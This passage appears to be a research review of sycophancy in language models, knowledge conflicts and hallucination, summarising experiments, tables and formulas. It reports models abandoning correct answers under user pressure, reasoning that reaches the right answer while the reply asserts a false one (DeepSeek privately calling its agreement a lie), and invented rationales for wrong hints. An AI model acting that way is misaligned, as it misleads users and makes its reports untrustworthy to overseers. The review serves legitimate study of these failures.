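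They then divided each written chain of reasoning into ten equal parts and repeated the measurement. When reasoning brought the model back to its original answer, the lean moved steadily from the suggestion toward that answer, and it moved the other way when reasoning led the model to accept the suggestion. This is partly because the researchers grouped the cases by final answer, so each group had to end on its own side. The starting points are more informative, because some answers began on one side and ended on the other, which could not happen if the prompt had fixed the outcome.

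### Whether suppression leaves a trace

In all four models that Duszenko and colleagues tested, sycophantic anchors were easier to distinguish from neutral sentences than correct anchors were. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in the Llama model and 3.1 to 6.3 in the others. They propose that a model that reasons correctly follows what it learned without conflict, while a sycophantic model has to suppress the answer it learned, which leaves a trace in its activations.

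If the hypothesis is right, the gap should be larger when the model is more confident of the right answer, because there is more to suppress, and the trace should be concentrated in the layers that select the answer. The paper states both predictions but does not test them. The first would be fairly easy to check, since the ten neutral attempts at each question already give a rough measure of confidence. To check the second, the researchers would have to probe the whole network. They chose their probes from the last quarter of the layers, and in both Qwen models the best layer was 21 of 28, the earliest in that range, so an even earlier layer may work better.

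Even if both predictions came true, something other than suppression could explain them. If a model strongly favors "Warsaw" and its input contains "London", the competition between the two answers could leave a trace even if nothing suppresses "Warsaw". Sycophantic anchors also differ from correct ones in content. Duszenko found the word "user" ten times as often in sycophantic anchors, while correct anchors contained more scientific vocabulary. Searching for "user" alone identified sycophantic anchors barely better than chance, but a probe can use many such differences at once.

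A more direct test would compare the right answer's raw logit with and without the user's opinion. If the opinion suppresses the right answer, that logit should fall. If the two answers simply compete, it should stay about the same while the logit of the user's answer rises above it. Wang and colleagues' decision score can't distinguish these outcomes. In the best-documented case of suppression in this field, two attention heads in GPT-2 instead lower the logit of the answer that appears in the prompt.

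### Reasoning that reaches one answer and a reply that gives another

Written reasoning gives another view of whether the right answer survives. Feng and colleagues first measured what reasoning does to the final answer. They tested six models on about 3,100 questions with definite answers. The table shows how often each model gave up an answer it had originally got right, after either a user's suggestion ("I think the answer might be...") or one attributed to a Stanford professor:

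| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

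Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six are old by now, and these rates probably don't describe current models.

The effect of mentioning a professor conflicts with another of Wang and colleagues' findings. When they had users describe themselves as beginners or experts, agreement changed by at most 4.4% in any model, and they concluded that models do not encode a user's expertise. The two studies roughly agree for Llama-3.1-8B, since mentioning the professor made no difference to its direct answers. But for Qwen-2.5-7B, which both studies tested, mentioning the professor more than doubled the rate. The experiments on authority vectors also found that Qwen's activations reflect how authoritative a claim sounds and that this influences its answer. Qwen may respond to a named outside authority but not to a user's description of themselves. Wang and colleagues' broader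 claim that models fail to represent authority seems too strong.

Reasoning can also mask sycophancy. When it ended in the suggested answer on these questions, the text most often supported a different answer, or none, before the model switched to the suggestion in its conclusion. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. Feng and colleagues found that length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone were nearly the same with and without a suggestion, so a reader who only skimmed the reasoning would have little reason to suspect sycophancy. When reasoning prevented a sycophantic answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion.

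Frontier models show a similar mismatch under longer pressure. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who firmly believes something false and argues for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. They used 100 questions that contain a false assumption. A run counted as a collapse only if the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. For models with readable reasoning, Claude Fable 5 then checked whether the right answer still appeared in the reasoning at the moment of collapse:

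| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Right answer still in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | No readable reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 26 of 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 76 of 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 79 of 95 |

Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement. DeepSeek gave in less often when the user followed fixed scripts from an earlier benchmark instead of adapting, collapsing in only 20% of cases within five turns. The models also collapsed less often when the false claim was a stereotype about a group, at rates of 20% to 62% after 25 turns.

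In one run, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and it held this position for eleven turns before agreeing with the user. In its reasoning at that point, DeepSeek described agreement as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

Tang and colleagues infer that the model chooses to please the user and that neither ignorance nor the loss of correct knowledge explains the collapse. Their data are better evidence against ignorance and lost knowledge than for a choice to please. In some collapses the model never stated the right answer. These were too few to change the conclusion for the commercial models (8 of 92 for DeepSeek), but they made up 37 of 88 collapses in the small open model Olmo-3-7B-Think, so its figure of 65% for reasoning that retains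 the right answer is hard to interpret.

However, the reasoning is still text, and by the time of the collapse the conversation usually contains the right answer, because the model gave it at the start. The model could repeat that answer even if its weights no longer favoured it in that context. SPINE therefore shows that the model had the right answer available when it conceded, but not whether the answer came from its weights or from the earlier turns. Finding out would require examining the model's activations.

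The source matters less for detection. A second model could compare the reasoning with the reply and flag any disagreement. In SPINE, this could have caught at most 76 of DeepSeek's 92 collapses and 26 of Claude Sonnet 5's 74. Claude's figure is lower because, when it collapsed, it often wrote no reasoning or wrote reasoning that didn't mention the right answer.

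## Is sycophancy a bid for approval or ordinary updating on new information?

When a user says "I think the capital of Poland is London" and the model agrees, one explanation is that training on people's preferences has taught it that agreement earns approval. The other is in-context updating, in which models revise their answers based on what is in the context. This is useful when a document corrects an outdated fact, but a user's opinion is also a claim in the context. On this view, factual sycophancy happens when the model gives that claim too much weight.

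Calling sycophancy a bid for approval can also mean either that people's ratings taught the model to agree during training, or that the model is trying to please the current user as it answers. A model that learned to agree from ratings could do so whoever the user is, so evidence against the second idea isn't necessarily evidence against the first.

### The case for approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes the answers it scores highly more likely. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features of the answers to predict people's choices in comparison data from Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, although truthfulness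 also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what optimisation does with such a preference. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ to

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes. Suppose the last factor is three times as large for agreeing with a false claim as for correcting it. A model that used to agree 20% of the time will then agree 43% of the time, but one that used to agree 1% of the time will only reach 3%. Optimisation amplifies a tendency that the model already has.

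Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The case supports the approval account, but OpenAI made several changes at once, and the complaints were more about flattery and validating users' anger or doubts than about false facts.

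People's preference for agreement is also weaker than this account might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was appropriate because the user was right. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Even a small preference can have a large effect if training optimizes for it strongly enough, and a model rewarded for agreeing with true claims may learn to agree in general.

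### Changing who makes the claim and who reads the answer

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for the updating explanation. They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They took questions that the models answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The sentence presented the option as the user's own belief or attributed it to a friend or stranger, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

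All these sources changed some answers, credible ones far more often than users, and users more often than friends or strangers. When the prompt gave only a source's track record (right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time), models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. A user who reported that a tool had returned the answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself did. The speaker was the same as in the plain user condition, but the evidence sounded better. This fits the earlier finding that a claim's stated authority affects the answers of smaller open models.

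In another test, a professor endorsed one wrong option and the user a different one. When the models changed their answer, they switched to the professor's option more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is hard to explain if sycophancy is mainly a bid for the user's approval.

The researchers also varied the audience, telling the model in one prompt that the user would see its answer and could respond, and in another that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. To check that the models had understood who would see the answer, the researchers added a choice whose best option depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

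But both prompts told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. This may have discouraged it from trying to please the user even when the user was watching, making the two conditions more alike. And if training has made agreement a habit, the model could agree even when no user is watching. The test is evidence against a calculated bid for this user's approval, but it provides little evidence about whether people's ratings created the tendency to agree.

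### How far an opinion should move a model

An opinion is evidence if people tend to be right about the subject, so some movement towards the user can be reasonable. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule to judge when a model has moved too far. They ask the model how probable an outcome $X$ is, and how probable a piece of evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true and if it were false. Consistency then requires that, after learning $E$, the model should give $X$ the probability

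$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

For example, a model reads the first half of a negotiation and assigns a 40% probability to a deal. The next part shows that the seller has lowered the price. The model assigns a price cut a probability of 60% if a deal is coming and 30% if not. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of a deal at 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%.

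Now the user says they expect a deal, and the model raises its estimate to 80%. This moves the odds from 4:3 to 4:1, so the model has treated the user's opinion as tripling the odds. That would be right if users were three times as likely to predict a deal when one is coming as when one isn't. If the model's own estimate of this ratio is only 1.5, the odds should rise to 2:1, or 67%, so 80% is 13 percentage points too high.

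*BASIL* measures error by comparing the 80% directly with the 57%. It doesn't estimate how informative the user is, so it counts the opinion's whole effect as a departure from the Bayesian answer. To control for this, Atwell and colleagues separately attribute the same opinion to a third party. If the third party's opinion raises the estimate to 67% and the user's raises it to 80%, the odds are twice as high when the opinion comes from the user, a difference of 0.69 in log-odds.

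In the main comparison, which covered conversations, moral judgements and cultural norms, all six models shifted more toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a third party. The extra shift in log-odds was about 0.07 in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but 1.16 in Llama-3.2-1B, enough to more than triple the odds. A third party's opinion alone produced about four fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift, so most of that model's apparent sycophancy was a response to anyone's opinion. Practically all of the Llama model's shift was specific to the user.

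Sycophancy can also bring a model closer to the Bayesian answer. If the model had estimated only 45% after the price cut and the user's opinion raised that to 55%, its estimate would be closer to the Bayesian 57%, though not because the model had weighed the evidence better. In these experiments, the user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it when the model had underreacted.

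*Pander Score* (2026) instead leaves out prompts that introduce new evidence and, in ordinary conversation, counts any remaining shift towards the user as sycophancy. This works when the user is very unlikely to know something the model doesn't. Otherwise, it could penalise a model for reasonably taking the user's word.

### Resisting users and accepting corrections

If the same process handles claims from users and from other sources, a model that resists users may also resist good corrections. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had answered incorrectly, which made up half of the set, and had either the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Opus 5 resisted most of these corrections too, adopting the right answer 21% of the time when the user suggested it and 27% when a credible source did. Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% and 98% of the time, respectively.

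Because these rates average over helpful and harmful suggestions, a low rate isn't necessarily good. The ratio between them is more informative. Sonnet 5's odds of adopting an answer were about 14 times as high for a credible source as for a user, while Opus 5's were only 1.4 times as high. Opus 5 would look much better on a test containing only users' false claims, even though it distinguished less between good and poor sources.

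Opus 5 may simply have been more certain of its answers, so the researchers also compared each model with itself, with and without instructions to be less agreeable towards the user. They also tried steering the open models. These measures reduced deference to both users and credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones). However, most of the source claims reached the model inside the user's message, so a model told to question the user might reasonably have questioned those claims too.

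Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models with DPO to keep correct answers when a user pushed back without evidence. They then measured how often the models corrected wrong answers when given a reference note. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure 32.9 points less often, but accepted corrections 53.7 points less often. On PopQA, it yielded 41.9 points less often and accepted corrections 9.6 points more often.

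The trade-off was common, though the PopQA result shows that it isn't inevitable. For each of the three models in which this training reduced yielding, it made at least one measure of updating worse on three of the four datasets. In Qwen3-8B, which already rarely yielded, the training increased yielding on every dataset. Training on both goals at once worked better, but still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

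### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

A correlation between two behaviours doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues tested this by deleting weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it gave up a correct answer because the user either suggested a wrong option or doubted the right one. They then estimated how setting each weight $w$ to zero would change the loss $\ell$, the negative log-probability of the sycophantic reply:

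$$\Delta(w) = -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

For example, a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of −5 scores 0.1, so removing it should make the reply about 10% less likely. The average over the 512 cases is the weight's pruning score.

To protect other abilities, the researchers used a second score, the average size of the predicted change, in either direction, on 512 neutral questions and ordinary instructions. They exempted the 0.005% of weights in each matrix that scored highest on it. They ranked the rest by pruning score within each matrix and zeroed the top 1,000 across the network, about one in ten million of the eligible weights.

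On new questions from the same datasets, Llama's sycophancy rate fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most general abilities remained intact, although Qwen's MMLU score fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

The researchers had selected the weights without using any reliable sources or correct suggestions, but the pruned models responded less to those too. The table shows how far a suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer:

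| Model | Suggested answer | User, original | User, pruned | Reliable source, original | Reliable source, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 19.06 | 13.29 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning weakened the effect of wrong suggestions by 35% when they came from users and by 40% when they came from reliable sources. In Qwen, the figures were 42% and 36%. The reductions for correct suggestions were also similar for both kinds of speaker, and in Llama they were larger than those for wrong suggestions, at 50% to 53%. So the deleted weights were hardly specific to users, as the updating account predicts.

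The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights they found, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. Chance would produce almost no overlap among billions of weights, and a set selected for factual recall shared only about 1%. But when they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, the overlap was 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen. The overlap between the two behaviours is thus a little under half the overlap between two selections for the same behaviour.

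This partial overlap shows that sycophancy and updating depend on some of the same weights, but not that they are the same process, because many of the other weights may matter only when the user is speaking. The shared weights may also have a more basic function than assessing evidence, such as copying an option that the prompt names. The comparison with factual recall can't rule this out, since the recall questions contained no suggested answer.

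There is some reason to suspect that Llama copies the answer a user suggests. Pruning reduced the effect of users' wrong suggestions by 35%, but it reduced the effect of their doubts about a correct answer, which offer no alternative to copy, by only 11%. In Qwen the reductions were similar, at 42% and 39%, so copying is a less likely explanation there. A useful control would be to select the weights to prune using prompts that merely mention an option.

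Ma and colleagues also found shared components. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential MLP neurons for yielding to pressure were also among the top 50 for accepting evidence. The steering directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. However, they computed both directions by comparing conversations with and without a second user message, so some of the similarity may reflect only the extra message. Removing the common part of the directions before steering increased the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36.

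### When sycophancy appears in training

If preference training creates sycophancy, models should show little of it before that stage. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested this on open models whose developers had released intermediate versions.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 over the course of training. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

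The preference stage is therefore probably not the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. People's preferences could still enter earlier, through the example answers used in SFT. OpenAI says that people or existing models write these answers, and an existing model may already have learned to please.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that a count of changed answers mixes together. The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 switches a model with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 5, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

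The measurements covered 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Post-training made the leads roughly 2 to 20 times as large, so released models switched less often without necessarily being less open to influence. Base models already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Across ten such comparisons, base and released models agreed on which claim had the larger effect in 196 of 200 cases. Stating only that "B" was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing it, which strengthens the suspicion that copying plays a part.

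The results were different when the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, abandoning 20% or fewer at nearly every level of certainty. Every post-trained version abandoned more than its base model. Released models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Preference training wasn't the main cause here either, since in the Tülu-3 family the tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it.

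Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They used moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then compared its response to an opposing opinion with its response to a neutral remark. Most models yielded to the opposing opinion before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, the opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.24 at first, and by 0.59 soon after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, a similar but smaller rise came only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

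Post-training then raised or lowered the overall amount of yielding, typically by about 0.11, but it largely determined which questions a model yielded on. To predict these questions for Tülu-3 8B, the analysis first accounted for changes that occurred without pressure. Adding results from the version produced by the model's own preference stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two models with similar average scores can therefore yield on quite different questions.

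The finding that base models rarely give in to objections doesn't hold in all three studies. Huang and Cai saw base models abandon verdicts, and base models scored 59% to 78% on Yang and colleagues' test of whether models drop correct answers. These included the Llama-3.1 base model that had mostly kept its answers in Yao and colleagues' study. But the objections in Yang and colleagues' test escalated to justifications and citations, and Huang and Cai's models had to defend verdicts they might never have chosen. Some newer base models were also trained on instruction data before post-training officially started. The finding is best limited to plain objections to a model's own multiple-choice answers.

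### Whether the accounts explain different behaviours

Updating is a good explanation of why models follow a false claim included in the question. The tendency exists in base models, increases with the credibility of the source and hardly depends on the audience. Models do give a user's claim more weight than an ordinary third party's, which a bid for approval might explain, but how much more varies greatly between models.

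Giving up an answer after a bare objection is harder to explain this way. An objection can be weak evidence, since people are more likely to ask "Are you sure?" when an answer looks wrong. But under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so firmly held answers should survive more often than loosely held ones. When the user objected by naming another option, the post-trained OLMo-2 models gave up every one of their most certain answers, and the released Llama-3.1 and Mistral models gave up nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance. It may come from preferences for agreement, or from example conversations where the assistant apologises and changes its answer whenever someone objects. Their experiments can't show which part of the training is responsible.

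A bid for approval is a more plausible explanation for flattery and emotional validation, where there is often no factual belief to update. Deleting the weights that supported factual sycophancy didn't consistently reduce these behaviours. After pruning, the average share of positive feedback on users' work rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. In Yang and colleagues' models, social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points during supervised fine-tuning, while scores for dropping correct answers fell.

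The same model may also give in for different reasons at different times. In the SPINE experiment, DeepSeek's reasoning described its agreement about traffic lights as a lie, which looks more like accommodating the user than changing its mind. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a multiple-choice answer alone.

If the behaviours have different causes, it may be possible to reduce one without losing the others. According to Yao and colleagues, a model that handles disagreement well keeps a firmly held answer when it meets an objection that comes with no support, gives credible sources more weight than discredited ones, and yields less when it is more certain. Each of these properties appeared in some of the 13 versions they tested, but none had all three.

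## Hallucinations, wrong answers and refusals to accept new facts

A model that handles a conflict badly can go wrong in different directions. It may adopt a false claim from the context, keep an outdated or mistaken answer from memory, or give an answer that neither source supports:

| Error | Context supports | Memory supports | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a false claim | London is Poland's capital | Warsaw | London |
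| Keeps an outdated answer | Spain are world champions | Argentina | Argentina |
| Invents an answer | London is Poland's capital | Warsaw | Kraków |

People often call all of these errors hallucinations, but the same change can reduce one and increase another. Training a model to rely more on documents in its input should make it give fewer outdated answers but repeat more false claims from those documents.

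A common technical division separates factuality hallucinations, which are false or unverifiable, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input, but it doesn't solve the problem. The answer "London" is false but faithful to the input, "Argentina" and "Kraków" are false and unfaithful, and "Warsaw" is correct but unfaithful.

### Whether conflict causes hallucination

Some researchers attribute hallucinations to conflicts between a model's training and its input. Experiments confirm this for false claims that a model adopts from its input. Lai and Huang gave models a false passage about events after the models had answered questions about them correctly on their own. Many switched to the false answer, and only the passage had changed. The explanation is weak for outdated answers, because the model would have given the same wrong answer without any context. It is not yet known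 whether conflict also makes models invent answers.

Models can also give wrong answers when nothing in the context conflicts with their training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked OLMo 2 models about recurring events, such as which city last hosted the Winter Olympics, with no document to contradict them. The base models named no valid title-holder for 15% of the prompts.

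Laraspata and colleagues tested whether hallucinations and knowledge conflicts look alike inside a model. They took probes trained to detect conflicts in Llama3-8B and applied them to three collections containing hallucinated answers. They reasoned that a false answer in the prompt should contradict what the model learned in training, so a conflict probe should detect it. The probes mostly failed to do so, with an AUROC close to 0.5 throughout the network. Accuracy reached about 65% in a few layers, but this is hard to interpret because one collection contained only hallucinated answers, so a probe that always reported a conflict would have been right every time on that collection.

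They also tried the reverse with Falcon-7B, an older open model, testing whether probes trained to detect hallucinations could distinguish the original passages in NQ-Swap from the altered ones. The probe on the output logits scored an AUROC of 0.517, and the probes on the activations never did much better than chance.

These results are only moderate evidence against the idea that hallucination and conflict share one internal signature. Transfer in each direction was tested on a single model, and the two directions used different models. The hallucination probe was also poor at detecting hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.655 on the logits, so it had little ability that could transfer. Conflict probes also transfer badly between two kinds of conflict, as with Yen's biographies.

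The larger problem is that the hallucinated answers were written by other models and given to Llama3-8B in its prompt. Processing a false answer may leave different traces in a model from generating one. Llama3-8B may also have learned nothing that contradicted the answer. HaluBench, one of the collections, supplies a passage with each question, but the prompt that Laraspata and colleagues describe contains only the question and the answer. Without the passage, a reader often couldn't tell that the answer was wrong.

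Even a perfect version of this test would not show whether contradictions make a model more likely to invent answers. They could have this effect even if the model's activations when it reads a contradiction look quite different from those when it invents an answer. The activations could also look alike only because both cases involve unfamiliar text.

A causal test needs the same question under different conditions. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, propose a measure for medical summaries that compares a model with and without the evidence it should summarise, using otherwise identical prompts. If $h_0$ is the rate of hallucination without the evidence and $h_1$ the rate with it, the share that the evidence removes is

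$$\text{HDI} = \frac{h_0 - h_1}{h_0}$$

Suppose the evidence supports 87% of the claims in each of two models' summaries, so $h_1$ is 13% for both. If, without the evidence, one model hallucinates in 52% of its claims and the other in 20%, their scores are 0.75 and 0.35. The second model was writing plausible summaries largely from memory, which the 87% figure doesn't show. Researchers could test conflict with the same design by replacing the evidence with a passage that contradicts the model's memory. A negative score would then mean that the contradiction had increased hallucination.

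The closest evidence comes from replies that match neither source, like many of DeepSeek V3's in Jeripity Venkata's tests. But this category can include refusals and hedged replies as well as invented answers.

A model can also invent material to support a false claim. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, use the term "sycophantic confabulation" for cases where a medical model makes up a rationale to justify a user's wrong hint. The forum post *Frontier LLMs retain correct knowledge as a negative* gives an example from physics. The prompt presented as established fact that objects in a vacuum fall at a speed proportional to their mass, and it prohibited any reference to the correct theory. Gemini accepted the premise, although one of the options was that the experiment was impossible. It then invented a "Neo-Aetheric Flux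 Constant", which appears in neither the prompt nor physics, and an equation to go with it. This is one anecdote, and a prompt that rules out the correct theory encourages invention. But it shows how a reply can combine an adopted claim with an invented one, and a simple count of hallucinations would not record which came first.

### Errors when documents disagree

Retrieved documents often contradict one another as well as the model's memory. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 such cases and sorted them into six types. In three types, one answer is right. A scientific claim may come with both real and fabricated evidence (misinformation), statements from different dates may disagree (temporal), or two chains of medical reasoning may lead to different diagnoses, with a mistake in one of them (inferential).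 In the other three, a good reply has to combine the documents, which may describe different people with the same name (ambiguity), take different political positions (perspective) or differ only in how specific they are (granularity).

The table shows how often five of the seven tested models found the right answer:

| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
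| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.5% | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

The newest of these models are from 2025, and current ones may well do better. The inferential scores of four quite different models are strikingly close, within two points of one another.

Most of the errors don't look invented. Yang and colleagues also split each reply into single claims and measured what share of them the documents supported. On misinformation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of supported claims (89.9%) but the second-lowest accuracy. It apparently took its wrong answers from the fabricated evidence, so they are adopted claims. A check for unsupported statements would have passed most of what it wrote.

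A model's activations can contain information about a conflict that the model fails to resolve. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B distinguished conflicting sets of documents from consistent ones with an AUROC above 0.85 for most types of conflict, usually in the middle or late layers. Temporal conflicts were among the earliest to become detectable, yet the model answered only 19.5% of those questions correctly. The probes may have detected other differences between the conflicting and consistent versions. But if they did detect conflict, better detection inside the model would not be enough to correct its answers.

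Yang and colleagues think that the position of the documents is a major obstacle. To measure how much each document influenced a summary, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A separate small model calculates $v(S)$, the average log-probability per token of the summary when the prompt contains only the set of documents $S$. To find the contribution of document $i$, imagine adding all $n$ documents to the prompt one at a time, in each of the $n!$ possible orders, and average the improvement that document $i$ brings:

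$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(B_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i)\right]$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of documents that come before document $i$ in a given order.

Suppose the summary scores −2.0 with neither of two documents, −1.0 with only the first, −1.6 with only the second and −0.8 with both. The first document improves the score by 1.0 alone and by 0.8 when added to the second, so its contribution is the average, 0.9. The second improves it by 0.4 alone and by 0.2 when added to the first, so its contribution is 0.3. The first document accounts for 75% of the total.

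In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the total in ambiguity conflicts, 38.4% in granularity conflicts and 35.0% in perspective conflicts. Given the average number of documents, equal shares would have been roughly 34%, 19% and 22%. The first document kept its advantage when the documents were shuffled, so the advantage isn't due to better documents coming first. All seven models showed this bias to some degree.

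This bias may not always run in the same direction. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Llama2-7B mostly followed whichever passage came last. Those prompts asked for a single answer about a fact the model remembered, while the Shapley values describe longer summaries.

It is also uncertain how much the bias contributes to the wrong answers, because Yang and colleagues measured it in summaries, not in the questions with one right answer. Their best evidence comes from steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's activation for all the documents together and the mean of its activations for each document alone, then used it to push the model towards that mean. Llama's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts and by 8 to 12 points on the other two types. GPT-OSS-20B's rose by 1 to 10 points. However, steering along a different direction, which makes a model rely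 more on context in general, also raised Llama's temporal accuracy to 34.7%, so much of that gain may have little to do with the order of the documents.

### Reasoning towards a wrong diagnosis

A model's final answer may not show where its reasoning went wrong. In *SICD*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Dang, Mazza and Pendgaonkar (2026) measured how far a wrong suggestion shifts a model's medical reasoning. They wrote ten emergency cases, each with one diagnosis that the evidence supported and one unrelated diagnosis from a different organ system.

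In the first case, the patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Under the mildest prompt, the model only has to give a step-by-step diagnosis. Under the next, it also has to consider hormonal explanations, and under the third, it has to frame every step in terms of hormonal disease. Under the strongest, it has to explain why the case is "actually Hashimoto's thyroiditis", a thyroid disease. Three models answered every version at three randomness settings, producing 360 chains of reasoning.

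The researchers matched the medical terms in each chain to a standard vocabulary and counted how many belonged to the correct disease ($c$) and how many to the wrong one ($w$). Their measure, the split density ratio, is

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{c}{c + w}$$

One passage mentions tachycardia, hypoxemia and pulmonary vessels, which fit the embolism, and then catecholamine and the adrenal medulla, which fit the hormonal explanation. The ratio is the share of disease terms that concern the right diagnosis, which here is 3/5, or 0.60.

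The ratio fell in all three models as interference increased, with correlations between −0.35 and −0.54. At the strongest level it was 0.38 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.34 for Llama and 0.52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini reinterpreted the patient's symptoms as signs of thyroid disease, while Claude Haiku explicitly rejected the false diagnosis in 80% of cases. Dang and colleagues report a stronger correlation for GPT-4o-mini in their abstract (−0.657) than any on their slides.

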